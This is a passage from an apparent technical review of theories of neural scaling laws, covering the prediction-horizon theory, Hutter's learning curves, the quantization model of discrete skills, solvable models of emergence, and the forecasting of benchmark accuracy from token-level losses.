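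### How the horizon grows with data

Suppose two words each make up 1% of a text. If they were unrelated at a distance of n tokens, 1 in 10,000 pairs of positions n tokens apart would contain the first word followed by the second. Suppose the true rate is 1.2 in 10,000. The excess, 0.00002, is the covariance of the two words at that distance. In a sample of D pairs, chance shifts the measured rate by about 0.01/√D, which equals the excess when D is 250,000. If the covariance were half as large, detecting it would take four times as many pairs.

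Cagnetta and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole vocabulary. For each distance n, they put the covariances of all pairs of tokens into one large table and compute its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern of correlation in the table. This strength falls roughly as n^-b, while the sampling noise in D training tokens falls as D^(-1/2). Apart from constants, the pattern is detectable as long as n^-b is larger than D^(-1/2), so the horizon is

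n* ∝ D^(1/(2b)).

In a collection of children's stories, b is 0.88. Doubling the distance weakens the correlation by a factor of 1.84 (2^0.88), so doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 (1.84^2) times as much data.

### From the horizon to the exponent

Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. This is the lowest average loss that any predictor limited to those n tokens could reach. The theory assumes that H_n falls towards a limit H_∞ as n^-g. A model that makes ideal use of everything within its horizon, and no use of anything beyond it, has a loss equal to H_n at n = n*. Substituting the horizon gives

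L - H_∞ ∝ (D^(1/(2b)))^-g = D^(-g/(2b)).

The data exponent is therefore g/(2b). It is larger when the entropy approaches its limit quickly as the context grows (a large g), and smaller when correlations fade quickly (a large b). For the children's stories, g is 0.325 and the exponent is 0.185:

| Horizon (tokens) | Data needed, relative to a horizon of 1 | Reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
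| 2 | 3.4 | 80% |
| 10 | 58 | 47% |
| 30 | 400 | 33% |
| 100 | 3,300 | 22% |

### Measuring the two statistics

Cagnetta and colleagues used WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They split both into tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192.

They obtained b by counting pairs of tokens. For TinyStories, they fitted a line to the correlations at 15 distances between 1 and 200 tokens. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and they fitted only the short range, where their models' horizons fell.

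Counting does not work for g, because there are 550 billion possible contexts of three tokens. Instead, they trained language models and recorded the average loss at positions with exactly n earlier tokens, called the n-gram loss, which can never be below H_n. As the training data grew, the n-gram losses for small n settled towards limits, and the slope of these limits against n gives g. Measuring g requires trained networks, as measuring intrinsic dimension did, but here several kinds of network gave consistent results, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. The WikiText value is less certain than the TinyStories one because it uses only the first three values of n, the only ones whose losses had clearly settled.

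| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent b | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent g/(2b) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, 5 smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all datasets in the fit (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

### How well the prediction fits

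To measure the data exponent, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset size and tuned its training settings. They also checked that larger models did no better, to confirm that only the amount of data limited performance. The predictions agree with the measured slopes without having been fitted to the curve of loss against dataset size. However, the TinyStories slope gets shallower when the fit includes larger datasets. This is consistent with the theory, which should fail once the horizon approaches the longest context a model can process.

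The n-gram losses provide a more detailed test. Each falls as data are added and levels off after the horizon passes n. If the theory is right, all these curves have the same shape, and the curve for n = 20 should be the curve for n = 10 moved to 3.4 times as much data and a 20% lower loss. Cagnetta and colleagues multiplied each loss by n^g and divided each dataset size by n^(2b), and the curves fell onto a single curve in both collections. The match visibly worsened when they moved b outside its error range or g further from its measured value.

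LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories were the one exception. Their curves matched best with b between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A value of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, yet the models' overall loss was still compatible with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

The horizons in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current language models train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of more than 100,000. With b = 0.88, extending a horizon from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data, but the slope changes in WikiText, so b may not stay constant over such a range.

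The assumption that entropy follows a power law has support at much longer context lengths. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used four large open models to measure how much the loss drops each time the context doubles. If H_n falls toward its limit H_∞ as n^-g, this drop should also shrink as n^-g, and measuring it doesn't require knowing H_∞. Across 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents, the drop followed a power law over three orders of magnitude in context length, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38. A second method, based on the information shared by neighbouring stretches of text, gave exponents about 0.06 higher.

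Lufkin and colleagues also found text for which the assumption fails. In Python and Rust code, the gain from doubling the context stays flat up to about a kilobyte, then declines. In proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the gain peaks at a few hundred bytes. No single g describes either kind of text, so the formula g/(2b) does not apply to them as it stands. The study did not measure b or train models on these collections, so it tests one of the theory's two inputs but not the predicted exponent.

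### Fast learning within the horizon

A model can also lose accuracy by making poor use of the tokens within its horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that, once there are enough data to use a token at a given distance, the loss from using it badly falls as D^-δ. Summed over all distances, these losses give a data exponent equal to the smaller of δ and g/(2b). The statistics of the text therefore determine the exponent only if δ is larger, meaning that the model learns to use nearby tokens faster than its horizon grows. If δ were 0.1 for TinyStories, a thousandfold increase in data would leave 50% of the reducible loss instead of 28%.

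They tested this condition on the n-gram losses for n up to 12. They used only datasets at least ten times larger than needed to detect correlations at that distance, so that any further improvement had to come from better use of tokens already within the horizon. After they subtracted a fitted floor, every curve fell faster than D^-0.185.

Kernel methods should fail this condition. They predict by comparing a new input with the training examples, using a fixed similarity measure. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, there are about 10^39 possible ten-token contexts, so almost every context is new and few training examples are close to it. Each extra token of context makes this worse. A deep network can learn that "dog" and "puppy" play nearly the same role and apply what it learned from sentences about one to sentences about the other. In a kernel method, the similarity measure would have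 to contain that information before training.

The evidence on kernels comes from artificial languages, where kernel methods and shallow networks failed to learn even simple grammars. Cagnetta and colleagues did not train kernel methods on TinyStories or WikiText. In one of the artificial languages, convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, learned from less data than the horizon argument suggests is necessary, so the horizon is not an absolute limit.

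### Power laws without power-law data

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers on data with no power laws. They connected 8,192 nodes with about 50,000 random links, so that each node had about 13 neighbours. A random walk moved at each step to a neighbour chosen with equal probability, and the list of nodes it visited served as the text. All nodes were about equally common, and correlations faded exponentially with distance in the text.

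The loss still followed power laws towards a floor, with an average exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. Power laws fit the data curves with about 24 times less squared error than the best exponential fits.

The horizon cannot explain these power laws. The next node depends only on the current one, so a horizon of one token is enough, and the model improves within it by learning which nodes are linked. A program that counted transitions would reduce its excess loss as 1/D, the variance-limited rate, so the transformers improved more slowly than counting would. The experiment is compatible with Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, in which the text sets the exponent only when the horizon is the bottleneck. But it also means that a power law in the loss is not evidence of one in the data.

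Barkeshli and colleagues then simplified real text in steps. They trained small models on educational web pages, had those models generate new text, and measured how the loss of two-layer transformers fell on each version. The simplest generator was a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one. In the table, ± is the spread between fits at different model or dataset sizes.

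| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 |

Simplifying the text roughly doubled the model-size exponent. Nearly all of the change came at the last step, from one-layer text to bigrams. The data exponent changed less, and its spreads at the two ends of the table barely overlap.

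The change in the model-size exponent counts against Liu and Gore's claim that data affect only the coefficients. But the models had two layers and a context of 50 tokens, and their exponents also depended on the training set-up. With a different scheme for initial weights and learning rates, a larger batch and a context of 100 tokens, the exponents for the same web pages were 0.35 for model size and 0.51 for data.

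### The conflict with steeper exponents

The predictions of 0.14 to 0.19 are well below most other estimates of the data exponent. The Chinchilla fits range from 0.28 to 0.46, and the one-third law for training time implies about 0.33. The difference has at least three possible explanations.

Liu and Gore attribute the difference to the stage of training. While a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, softmax is only weakly nonlinear and the structure of the data determines the exponent. The one-third law applies later in training.

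This order is hard to explain if each mechanism adds its own term to the loss. The term that falls more slowly would then dominate late in training, so the horizon term would have to shrink or stop for some other reason. The TinyStories experiments also show no sign of a steeper stage, since the measured slope falls as larger datasets are included. A steeper stage might still begin beyond their range, or the limited context length might have hidden it.

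The measurements also differ in which resource was limited. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the lowest loss that a fixed amount of text allows, with enough computation to reach it. The one-third law describes training on fresh text, where data and steps increase together. Liu and colleagues call these the static and the dynamic view, respectively. Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited by the number of steps, so further passes over the same text could keep lowering the loss, whereas in the horizon theory, repetition cannot reveal a correlation that the sample is too small to show.

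The third possible reason is that Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract the floor from the loss. The formula g/(2b) gives the exponent of the reducible loss, but they fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss. The slope of the whole loss equals the exponent of the reducible loss multiplied by the reducible share, so a true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.185 if about 55% of the loss were reducible. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the fitted model-size exponent of the Pythia models.

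This objection does not invalidate the comparison between prediction and measurement. Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted g without a floor, and if the loss equals the entropy at the horizon, ignoring the floor flattens both curves in the same proportion. But their exponents are not directly comparable with the Chinchilla values, which exclude the floor.

The floor is probably not the whole explanation either. It doesn't affect the entropy exponents of Lufkin and colleagues, yet combining those with a b of 0.9 gives data exponents of only 0.15 to 0.21. An exponent of 1/3 would require a b of about 0.4 to 0.6. This is only a rough check, because b is unknown for those books and documents. A better check would measure g, b and the reducible loss on the same text, with datasets large enough for horizons of thousands of tokens.

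### Which dependencies come first

Unlike the theories based on dimension or superposition, the horizon theory predicts an order of learning in terms of the text itself, with dependencies between nearby tokens becoming usable before those between distant ones. With b = 0.88, a model needs about 58 times as much data to start using tokens ten positions back as to start using the previous one.

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart studied artificial languages in which hidden symbols expand into smaller symbols and finally into tokens, much as a sentence divides into phrases and words. Correlations between tokens farther apart made it possible to reconstruct symbols higher in this tree. More data makes these longer-range correlations measurable, so it should reveal larger units of structure, from word groups to whole sentences.

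How quickly the horizon grows with data depends on b, which the measured data exponent alone does not determine. If g and b were both half as large, the exponent g/(2b) would still be 0.185, but doubling the horizon would take 1.8 times as much data instead of 3.4 times.

Even with b, the theory does not identify which abilities depend on a given distance. A model might use text twenty tokens back to match a pronoun to a name, close a quotation or keep to the topic, and the covariance table combines all of these. One could sort tasks by the distances they depend on, but a task may become learnable much later than its distance suggests. The theory uses the strongest correlation at each distance to predict when a model can start using that distance, and that correlation may come from common words unrelated to the task.

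Some abilities, such as addition, do not show up in these correlations. When two random digits are added, knowing one of them does not help predict the last digit of the sum, which is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The last digit is therefore uncorrelated with each of the two digits, although together they determine it. All three tokens can lie within five positions of one another, well inside the horizon of a model trained on little text, but the horizon does not indicate how much data the model needs to learn to add.

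## Exponents from a list of discrete skills

Addition doesn't show up in the correlations between pairs of tokens, but it is the kind of ability people want a theory of scaling to predict. One family of theories therefore starts from a list of skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. In these theories, some skills are useful more often than others, and the reducible loss comes from the skills the network still lacks.

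### Memorizing a list of items

Hutter (2021) worked out the simplest version in *Learning Curve Theory*. The error of a model with a fixed number of parameters typically falls as 1/√D or 1/D, where D is the number of examples, but the measured exponents of large networks were below 1/2. Hutter conjectured that exponents this small require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something new to learn.

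His data consist of an infinite list of items, each with a fixed label. Item i turns up with probability p_i. The learner stores every item it sees, recalls the label if the item turns up again, and makes an error on any new item. After D examples, item i is still missing with probability (1 - p_i)^D, so the expected error is the sum over all items of

p_i × (1 - p_i)^D.

Suppose that p_i is proportional to i^-(1+α), a power law like that of word frequencies. The exponent then follows in three steps:

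1. After D examples, the learner has probably seen the items with a probability above about 1/D.
2. These are roughly the first D^(1/(1+α)) items on the list.
3. The items beyond rank n have a total probability proportional to n^-α, so the error falls as D^(-α/(1+α)).

With α = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and with α = 0.1 it is 0.09. If the probabilities instead fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. If the list is finite and all items are equally common, the error falls exponentially with D. Hutter also tried the words of a real book. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because a book contains a finite number of different words.

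The learner in Hutter's model never generalizes, so seeing 3 + 4 doesn't make it any better at 4 + 3. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believes it captures a true reason why error falls as a power law in data. His analysis doesn't cover model size.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced the items with skills and extended the argument to model size. They use the word quantum for an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm. Their theory rests on three hypotheses:

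- Prediction breaks down into a list of quanta, and the loss depends on which of them the network has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The share of predictions that use the k-th quantum is proportional to k^-(1+α).

Suppose also that each prediction depends on a single quantum, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on every prediction that uses it. A network with the first n quanta then has a reducible loss proportional to the total share of all the others, which is n^-α. What remains is to work out how many quanta a given resource buys:

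- **Parameters.** If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, and the loss falls as N^-α.
- **Data.** If a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, D examples are enough for the quanta with a share above τ/D. Their number grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(-α/(1+α)).
- **Training steps.** If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its share, the exponent is again α/(1+α).

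The exponent for data is smaller because a rare quantum takes no more parameters to learn than a common one, but it takes far more text to find τ examples of it. The formula for model size is the same as for weak superposition, with unlearned quanta in place of dropped features. Michaud and colleagues also checked what happens if the loss from missing a quantum is higher for rarer quanta, as it is for rarer tokens in a model that knows only token frequencies. The power law still holds in that case, but with a logarithmic correction.

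Havrilla and Liao's formulas start from the dimension of the data rather than from discrete skills, but they imply the same relation between the two exponents. So even if measured exponents fit this relation perfectly, that would not be evidence that networks learn discrete skills.

### How abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve

Take α = 0.5, and let a missing skill cost 1 nat on each prediction that uses it and a learned skill cost nothing. The average loss starts at 1 nat and goes down one step per skill:

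| Skill just learned | Share of predictions that use it | Average loss before | Average loss after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 38% | 1.000 | 0.617 | 38% |
| 10th | 1.2% | 0.248 | 0.236 | 4.9% |
| 100th | 0.038% | 0.07675 | 0.07637 | 0.5% |
| 1,000th | 0.0012% | 0.02422 | 0.02420 | 0.05% |

In every row, the loss on the skill's own task falls from 1 nat to zero. Learning the nth skill lowers the average loss by a fraction of about α/n, which soon becomes too small to see on a plot. The average loss falls by 68% from the 10th skill to the 100th and by another 68% from the 100th to the 1,000th, so the staircase looks like a straight line on a log-log plot. Getting from the 10th skill to the 100th takes ten times as many parameters but 32 times as much data.

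With exponents like those of language models, the list of skills has to be very long. If α is 0.083, a network that has learned the million most common skills still lacks the one it needs in about 30% of predictions. Halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

### The parity experiments

To see whether a real network can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with a known list of skills. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask uses its own fixed set of three of the other 100 bits, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The answer is uncorrelated with any one of the three bits. The frequency of the k-th subtask was proportional to k^-1.4, so α was 0.4.

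One experiment used networks with a single hidden layer, varying the width from 10 to 500 units and the dataset from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different scales, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the average loss across subtasks followed a power law. Parameter scaling was noisier than data scaling, possibly because the random starting weights affect which subtasks a small network learns.

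The theory predicted the exponents less accurately than the qualitative pattern. It predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. Part of the gap arises because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. The time to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power -0.81 instead of -1, which would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The researchers repeated the experiments with other values of α, and for small α the data exponent was also well above the prediction. They attribute this to stopping training before the network had learned all the subtasks it could. The number of subtasks a network could eventually learn did grow with the data about as predicted.

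The researchers put discrete, independent, equally difficult subtasks into the data, so the experiment can show that the mechanism works but not that language has the same structure.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

For language, Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of unseen text. They left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend. Across the six smaller models, the average loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 in model size. From this, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps. The measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06, so learning was slower than predicted, whereas in the parity experiments it was faster. The slower learning may be partly because a small model's loss curve flattens as the model approaches its limit.

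If each token depended on one quantum, its loss should drop at one model size and stay flat elsewhere. Some tokens behaved like this, but on most, the loss improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues, borrowing from genetics, call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, on the assumption that several quanta contribute to the same prediction. That assumption makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can add up to any gradual curve. They acknowledge that treating learning as a smooth process might be simpler. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

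It would help to identify quanta independently of the loss curves, and Michaud and colleagues tried to do this with gradients. The gradient of the loss on one token shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that prediction. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly, excluding those it could predict by copying from earlier in the passage, and used the gradients to sort the tokens into 400 clusters.

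Many of the clusters, but not all, made sense as skills. One contained numbers that continue a sequence. Most clusters consisted of cases of a single token, and the context usually called for that token for the same reason in each case. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster contained commas after opening phrases such as "All of a sudden", and another contained nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

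The theory also predicts that, with α = 0.083, the size of the k-th largest cluster should be proportional to k^-1.083. Michaud and colleagues measured a power of about -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and describe the agreement as tentative. The test is weak. Powers between -1.04 and -1.44 correspond to loss exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both the Kaplan value of 0.076 and the Chinchilla value of 0.34. When they applied the method to a parity network whose true power was -1.4, it returned about -1.1. The clusters also came only from tokens that the model already predicted well, while the loss exponent depends on the skills it has yet to learn.

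### Predicting when a skill emerges

The quantization model assumes that skills appear abruptly but doesn't derive this from training. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives it for the parity problem. The paper represents the k-th skill as a function g_k. When the input specifies the k-th subtask, g_k equals 1 or -1, depending on the parity, and otherwise it equals 0. No two of these functions are nonzero on the same input, so they are orthogonal, and the model can learn each one without affecting the others.

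The model's output is the sum of a_k × b_k × g_k over the skills, and training adjusts the two numbers a_k and b_k. Their product is the strength of the skill, R_k, which should end up at a target value S. With unlimited data, gradient descent gives

R_k / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_0 - 1) × e^(-c p_k T)),

where R_0 is the small initial strength, p_k the frequency of the skill, T the training time and c a constant. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off. The rise is sudden because each of the two numbers grows in proportion to the other, so progress speeds up further progress. The time of the rise is proportional to 1/p_k, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed.

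The model gives the same exponents as the quantization model for parameters, data and time, and adds one for compute. The best use of compute is to train a network just long enough to learn the rarest skill it has room for. A network with room for N skills needs a training time proportional to N^(1+α), so compute grows as N^(2+α) and the loss falls as compute to the power -α/(2+α). The best network size grows as compute to the power 1/(2+α), which is 0.43 for α = 0.34, somewhat below the 0.50 that Hoffmann's team measured.

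In Nam's solvable model the functions g_k are built in, whereas a real network has to discover them. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with one extra constant per resource, which they fitted to a network trained on a single skill. Discovering a skill slowed training by a factor of 22, required about 800 examples of the skill, and took about 4 hidden units. They then predicted, without further fitting, when the five skills of a larger problem with α = 0.6 would appear. The constants imply these thresholds:

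| Skill | Share of examples | Dataset with 800 examples of the skill | Hidden units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 17,700 | 20 |

The predictions matched the networks' behavior well. In a small transformer, the times at which five skills emerged also grew as k^(1+α), as expected. The networks differed from the predictions in three ways. They took longer than predicted to perfect a skill, because their hidden units learned at different speeds. As the dataset grew, skills appeared more abruptly than predicted, perhaps because networks treat a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise. Networks with few hidden units sometimes learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one.

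This is the most direct prediction of skills in any of the theories so far, and it works because the five skills are equally hard. Each is a parity of three bits, so the threshold of 800 examples measured for one skill applies to the other four. If the second skill had needed 8,000 examples, it would have appeared at a dataset size of 41,000, after all the others. Predicting a language model's skills this way would require a separate threshold for each skill, and measuring each threshold means training a network until it learns that skill.

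### Skills that compete for training

In the solvable model, each skill develops independently of the others. But when Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other, the network started to make rapid progress on the rarer task only after learning the common one. It then learned the rarer task far sooner than a tenfold difference in frequency would suggest. They call this pattern the Domino effect.

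The optimizer causes this. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a skill that appears a tenth as often gets updates a tenth as large. Adam, which Liu's team used, rescales each parameter's changes to a similar size. Its extreme form, SignGD, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. While a common skill still has a large gradient, it determines nearly all the signs, and the network makes almost no progress on the rare skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient vanishes, and the rare skill gets full-size updates.

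The Domino model is the simplest of three models that describe skill learning at different levels of detail. In it, the network learns skills one at a time, and each takes equally long. The total training time needed to reach the n-th skill is therefore proportional to n, whereas in the quantization model it is proportional to n^(1+α). With α = 0.5, learning the first hundred skills takes 100 times as long as learning the first one in the Domino model, and 1,000 times as long in the quantization model. Because the number of learned skills in the Domino model grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the loss falls with training steps with exponent α, the same exponent as for model size.

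The Domino model follows from a more general model that divides training effort among skills according to their frequency and how much of each remains to be learned. But the derivation requires each skill to be far more common than the next, and in a power law this fails after the first few skills. With α = 0.5, the hundredth skill is only 1.5% more common than the next. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues found that skills were clearly learned one after another only for steep frequency distributions and the first few skills. Otherwise, the learning curves were smoother and overlapped.

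The evidence from measured exponents is also mixed. The paper points out that the corrected Chinchilla fit agrees better with equal exponents for steps and parameters than with the quantization model, but Bahri and colleagues' duality also predicts equal exponents. When Liu's team repeated the 500-task parity experiment with different Adam settings, the exponents changed. With the best-performing settings, they mostly fell between the predictions of the quantization and Domino models. All these runs used the same skills with the same frequencies, so the exponents depended partly on the training method.

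Liu and colleagues' Geometry model adds interference between skills. Each skill is a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and its level is the distance that the parameters have moved along that direction. If there are more skills than parameters, the directions overlap, as in superposition, so progress on one skill helps some others and harms the rest. In simulations with 1,000 skills, interference changed the exponents considerably. With frequencies proportional to 1/k, the Geometry model gave a model-size exponent of about 0.34, while the quantization model and the Domino model both give zero. The 0.34 matches the Chinchilla value, but Liu and colleagues do not derive it. It comes from a simulation with a finite list of skills and holds for up to about 250 parameters. At about 600 parameters, the loss dropped suddenly.

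Interference also weakens the link between the frequency of skills and the order in which they develop. With 10 parameters and up to 100 skills, some skills never developed, and a few ended up worse than random guessing because their directions opposed those of common skills. Others improved and then declined, and frequency alone would not have predicted which skills had these outcomes.

### Where a list of skills might come from

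All these models assume that the frequencies follow a power law. Brill, in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive the power law from percolation theory, which describes how random connections join points into clusters. A standard example is water seeping through porous rock, where the water stays in separate pockets unless enough channels are open for it to pass through.

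The points here are possible inputs, arranged on a grid with many dimensions. Brill connects two neighbouring inputs if the same function can handle both, so a cluster is a set of inputs that belong to one subtask. A general-purpose learner has no built-in knowledge of how inputs relate to tasks, so he treats the connections as random, each present with probability p. There is a critical value of p at which the structure changes:

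- Below it, the inputs form many separate clusters, and large ones are exponentially rare.
- At the critical value, cluster sizes follow a power law with no upper cut-off. Each cluster is a discrete subtask, as in the quantization model.
- Above it, one giant cluster contains most of the connected inputs. There is a single function to learn on a single manifold, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

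At the critical value, in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(-5/2), and each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4. Brill concludes that the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(-2), so α is 1. This step is doubtful because Brill ranks clusters by the share of points in clusters of at least a given size, but a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large. That number is proportional to s^(-3/2), so the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(-2/3). Most inputs would then be in small clusters, and the quantization argument would give no power law.

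The two kinds of scaling combine in the same way whatever this value is. A network has to find each cluster and fit the function on it. By the cube argument, the loss on a cluster of dimension d falls with exponent 4/d in the capacity devoted to it. When 4/d is much larger than α, the network fits each cluster quickly, so the total loss depends mainly on how many clusters it has reached and falls with exponent α. When 4/d is much smaller than α, the network spends its capacity refining its fit on a few large clusters, and the exponent is 4/d. With Brill's values, 4/d and α are both 1, which is the boundary between the two cases.

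In this model, a network can partly learn a quantum. The best strategy is to give capacity to the largest cluster first and start on the next one when that reduces the loss more than adding capacity to clusters already started, so the network masters each subtask gradually while it takes up new ones. Whether language has a list of skills at all would depend on p, the degree to which neighbouring contexts call for the same behaviour, which nobody has measured for text.

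### Frequency, difficulty and dependence

These theories predict the order in which a model learns skills, which average loss cannot reveal. They tie that order to how often each skill helps predict the text, which could in principle be counted. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a capability by estimating this frequency. They also offer an explanation for why some benchmarks improve suddenly and others gradually. A task that depends on one quantum, or discrete skill, should improve in a single step. One whose questions draw on the quanta ranked 10, 1,000 and 100,000 should improve in three steps, spread over a 10,000-fold range of model sizes.

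Such a forecast, however, needs a list of skills, which the theories take as given. For the parity problem, the researchers wrote the list themselves. For language, they found candidate skills by clustering the behaviour of a model that had already learned them, and they chose the number of clusters. There is also no fixed rule for how finely to divide skills. For example, splitting "continuing a numbered sequence", a fairly common quantum, into Roman numerals, dates and list items gives several rarer quanta, each predicted to appear at a larger scale.

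Differences in difficulty can change both the order in which skills are learned and the scaling exponent. If a network first learns the skills that reduce the loss most per parameter, a skill used half as often as another but needing a tenth of the parameters should be learned earlier. If rarer skills are harder, so that the k-th most common skill needs a number of parameters proportional to k, then learning n skills takes a number roughly proportional to n^2. With α = 0.5, the exponent then drops from 0.5 to 0.25, although the frequencies are the same.

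Michaud and colleagues also treat quanta as independent, though they write that a hierarchy, in which some quanta build on others, might be more realistic. A network would then have to learn a rare skill before any common skill that relies on it. Liu and colleagues show that dependence can also produce the Domino effect, so if a network learns one skill after another, the order alone is not enough to tell whether the second was rarer or depended on the first.

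For one kind of hierarchy, theorists can calculate how many examples a network needs. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model with tree-structured artificial languages like those of Cagnetta and Wyart. With v symbols, m possible expansions for each and L levels, a deep network needs a number of examples proportional to v × m^L to work out the top symbol, and its error drops sharply at about that point. If m is 10, each extra level multiplies the required data by ten. In Hutter's model, by contrast, the learner needs to see an item only once, regardless of how many levels underlie it.

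## Why an exponent does not identify the skills

Each theory so far derives an exponent from a few assumptions about the data or the network. The table compares what the theories imply about how fast the average loss falls, the order in which skills appear, and what those skills are.

| Mechanism | What goes in | Exponent (how fast the loss falls) | What it depends on in the data | Order of skills | Which skills |
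|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Intrinsic dimension d, smooth target | At least 4/d for parameters or data | Number of directions in which the data vary | Parts of lower dimension sooner, other things being equal | No answer |
| Plentiful resource | Random variation that averages out | 1 in data or width | Nothing | No answer | No answer |
| Random features | Spectrum 1/i^(1+α), random target | α for parameters and data | The spectrum | High-variance directions first | No answer |
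| Weak superposition | Feature frequencies i^-a | a - 1 in width | Feature frequencies | Frequent features first | Only with a ranked list of features |
| Strong superposition | Many more features than dimensions | About 1 in width | Almost nothing, unless frequencies fall steeply | No answer | No answer |
| Softmax | Peaked targets, some close calls | 1/3 in training time | Whether the targets are peaked | No answer | No answer |
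| Similar layers | Independent errors that average out | 1 in depth | Whether the task needs many layers | No answer | No answer |
| Prediction horizon | Correlation exponent b, entropy exponent g | g/(2b) in data | How fast correlations fade and entropy falls | Short-range dependencies first | No answer |
| Discrete skills | Skill frequencies k^-(1+α) | α for parameters, α/(1+α) for data | Skill frequencies | Common skills first, if equally hard | Only with a ranked list of skills |

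Most of the orders concern directions, features or distances in the text, which someone still has to match to tasks. Only two of the theories can identify what a model has learned, and only if the researcher already has the list.

### Averaging over tasks

The test loss is an average over every kind of text in the test set, and many combinations of losses on those kinds of text have the same average. If half the test tokens are code and half are dialogue, a model with a loss of 1 nat on code and 3 on dialogue has the same test loss as a model with those two numbers reversed. A theory could predict the average of 2 nats exactly without predicting which of the two models a developer will get.

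In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. They trained a small network to forecast a language model's later benchmark accuracy from its accuracy over the first 20% of training. One version also received the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual test tokens, a second received their average instead, and a third received no information about the loss.

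Of the three forecasters, the one given individual token losses had the smallest error on all ten benchmarks listed. The one given the average loss did worse than the one given no loss information on eight of the ten. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the typical errors were 0.5 percentage points with individual token losses, 0.9 with no loss information and 1.8 with the average loss.

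The average made forecasts worse, which is surprising because the network could have learned to ignore it. The training runs came from 24 different corpora, so a link between average loss and accuracy that held for some of them may have misled the forecaster on others. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, had an error of 3.56 points across 66 tasks, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The forecaster with individual tokens had an error of 1.99 points.

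### Relabelling the skills

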